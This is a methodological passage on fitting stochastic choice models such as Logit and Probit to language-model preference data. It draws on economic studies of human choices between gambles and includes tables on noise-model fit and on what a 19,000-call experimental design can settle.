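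The same idea works for any feature of the data. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) used an index to measure how well a person's choices between gambles fit a few simple rules, such as taking the gamble with the better most likely payoff. The index is 1 if a single rule can account for every choice. It averaged 0.545 in the main data set, in which 686 people made at least 400 choices each. That average is hard to interpret alone, because the rules include always taking the left gamble and always taking the right one, which together guarantee an average of about 0.52.

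Seror therefore fitted a noisy version of prospect theory to each person, simulated choices from the fit, and recalculated the index. For 61.5% of people, the real choices were significantly more concentrated on a few rules than the simulated ones. With BEAST, a leading predictive model for this kind of choice, the share was 52.9%. When the simulation also redrew the list of problems that each person faced, the share for prospect theory dropped to 23%. Likewise, if the result of an experiment on a language model depends on which 20 options the researcher happened to pick, simulations that keep those options fixed will overstate how general the result is.

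A subtler problem is that the parameters used in the simulation come from the same data as the test. Seror checked this with further simulations and found that the test may be conservative, meaning it rejects a correct choice model less often than the stated 5%.

### Comparisons without sampling error

First-token probabilities remove sampling error, so one run per prompt is enough to distinguish a P(A,C) of 0.880 from one of 0.890. Comparing every pair of 20 options in both orders takes 380 runs. The number of trials is no longer meaningful, so AIC, BIC and p-values lose their usual purpose. No restricted choice model will fit exactly, so the researcher has to compare the size of the misfit with how much the probabilities change when the prompt is reworded, as with the tests for a ranking.

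Suppose rewording a question shifts the log-odds of each pair by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The test of a triple adds the log-odds for A over B and B over C and subtracts the log-odds for A over C, so the result has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √3, or 0.52. In the example with 0.73, Logit and Probit differ by only 0.10 in the log-odds of A over C. Telling them apart on this triple would take about 210 wordings, even with each wording's log-odds measured exactly.

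Whether Probit fits a language model's choices can depend on the sampling temperature, a complication that doesn't arise with people. If first-token probabilities follow Logit at temperature 1, they follow it at every temperature, because changing the temperature multiplies all the log-odds by the same number. But suppose the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.890, which fit Probit at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, they become 0.880, 0.880 and 0.985, whereas under Probit the first two imply 0.991 for the third. A Probit fit to one-token answers therefore describes the language model at only one temperature, which is a good reason to start with Logit for such answers. This argument doesn't extend to a language model that reasons first, because its choice probability is an average over many pieces of reasoning.

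### What comparisons on human choices have found

Economists have fitted competing noise models to people's choices between gambles for decades. *Models of stochastic choice and decision theories* (Blavatskyy and Pogrebna, 2010) combined seven theories of decision-making with five noise models. Both the ranking of the theories and the estimates of their parameters changed with the noise model. *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk* (Wilcox, 2008) concluded that the choice of noise model may matter far more for prediction than the choice between expected utility and rank-dependent utility.

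Drichoutis and Lusk fitted different noise models to the same set of students' choices. Under expected utility, the estimated coefficient of risk aversion stayed between 0.58 and 0.68. Under rank-dependent utility, it ranged from −0.50 (strongly risk-seeking) to 0.65 (clearly risk averse). A claim that a language model is risk averse or violates expected utility should therefore be checked under at least two noise models.

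Models whose noise depends on the pair have done well in some of these comparisons. Wilcox (2015), *Error and Generalization in Discrete Choice Under Risk*, ran an experiment and used one part of the choices to predict the rest. Three models with this kind of noise, including contextual utility and decision field theory, predicted better than simple Logit.

However, the evidence doesn't identify one best model. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, fitted five noise models to the choices of each of 253 people in Denmark, who had answered up to 40 questions about gambles. The models differ in which quantity fluctuates. One set of fits gave each person their own noise level and lapse rate, and the other used the same values for everyone.

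| What the noise affects | People it fits best, individual noise levels | People it fits best, shared noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 99 | 32 |
| Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | 60 | 63 |
| Payment that would make the worse gamble as good as the better one | 104 | 47 |
| Degree of risk aversion | 102 | 51 |
| Expected utility, divided by the range of utilities in the pair | 68 | 60 |

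The middle column adds up to more than 253 because of ties. For example, 38 people made choices that fit expected utility without mistakes, and every noise model can reproduce those choices. With so few answers from each person, similar results for the noise models are unsurprising and do not show that the models are equally accurate.

The estimates of risk aversion were more stable than the results on which noise model fit best. When each person had their own noise level, all five models gave similar estimates for most people. But adding noise to expected utility and assuming that everyone was equally noisy compressed all the estimates into a narrow range between −1 and 1, and moved the estimate by more than 0.2 for 164 of the 253 people. The size of a utility difference changes with risk aversion, so one noise level can't suit both cautious and bold people. A study that fitted one noise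 level to a dozen language models and then compared their attitudes to risk would have the same problem.

### A design with 20 options and 19,000 calls

Suppose a researcher picks 20 outcomes and asks about all 190 pairs in both orders, 50 times per order, each time in a new conversation at temperature 1. That is 190 × 2 × 50 = 19,000 calls, or 100 per pair. The researcher randomizes the labels on each call and keeps the wording the same.

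| Question | Can the design settle it? |
|---|---|
| Which option wins a given pair? | Usually, if the true choice probability is at least 0.72, after correcting for 190 tests |
| Does the first position have an advantage on average? | Yes, if the first option wins at least 51% of all trials |
| Do three options form a cycle? | Usually, if each link has a probability of at least 0.70; rarely at 0.60 |
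| Does Logit fit? | Yes, if its predictions are off by more than 2 or 3 percentage points on a typical pair |
| Is one option's utility much noisier than the others'? | Yes, if the noise is several times as large |
| Is the noise Logit or Probit? | Only if the options are far apart and lapses are rare |
| Does the language model draw a different ranking for each call? | No |
| Do the results hold for other wordings or formats? | No |

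Several of these answers depend on how the researcher analyzes the data. To test for a cycle, the researcher can require a significant majority in each of its three pairs. This test detects the cycle about 94% of the time if the true probability of choosing the favored option is 0.70 in every pair, but only about 10% of the time if it is 0.60. The 20 options form 1,140 triples, but chance alone would rarely produce even one cycle that passes, because all three majorities must be significant and run in the same circular direction.

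For Logit, the researcher should keep the two presentation orders of each pair separate, because pooling them distorts the choice probabilities. With 20 options, this gives 380 choice probabilities. Logit with a constant position effect has 20 parameters, which leaves 360 restrictions.

An experiment's ability to distinguish Logit from Probit depends mostly on how widely the options' utilities are spread. Suppose Logit is true and the utilities are evenly spaced, with the best option chosen over the worst 99% of the time. By a large-sample approximation, Logit will then fit better than Probit in about 95% of experiments. This falls to about 80% if both models include a free lapse rate, because lapses can have a similar effect to the longer tails of Logit noise. If the utilities are so close together that the best option is chosen over the worst only 87% of the time, Logit will fit better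 in about 60% of experiments, which is little better than chance.

One very noisy option is easier to detect. If an option's noise has three times the standard deviation of the others', then under Probit an option that would otherwise beat it 90% of the time does so only 72% of the time. The choice probabilities in all 19 of its pairs are pulled toward 50% in the same way. It is harder to tell whether the option is noisy or the language model switches between rankings that place it differently. Probit with unequal variances has 38 free parameters and a mixture of two Logits has 39, so the number of parameters won't decide between them. Held-out pairs might, if the two models make different predictions. A cycle in the majority choices would be evidence against independent normal noise but not against a mixture.

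More calls of the same kind would not answer the last two questions in the table. To address the one about wordings, the researcher can split the same 19,000 calls across five wordings, with ten repeats of each wording in each order. If the choice probability for a close pair varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the earlier example, this cuts the standard error from about 0.11 to about 0.07. Each pair still gets 100 trials, so the test for a majority loses little power.

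To find out whether the language model draws a ranking for each call, the researcher needs episodes with several answers after one shared piece of reasoning. A few hundred such episodes would add little to the 19,000 calls. To compare decision field theory with Probit, the researcher would also need to record where the first candidate answer appears in each piece of reasoning. This comparison works best with pairs of similar outcomes, which a list of 20 assorted outcomes may not contain.
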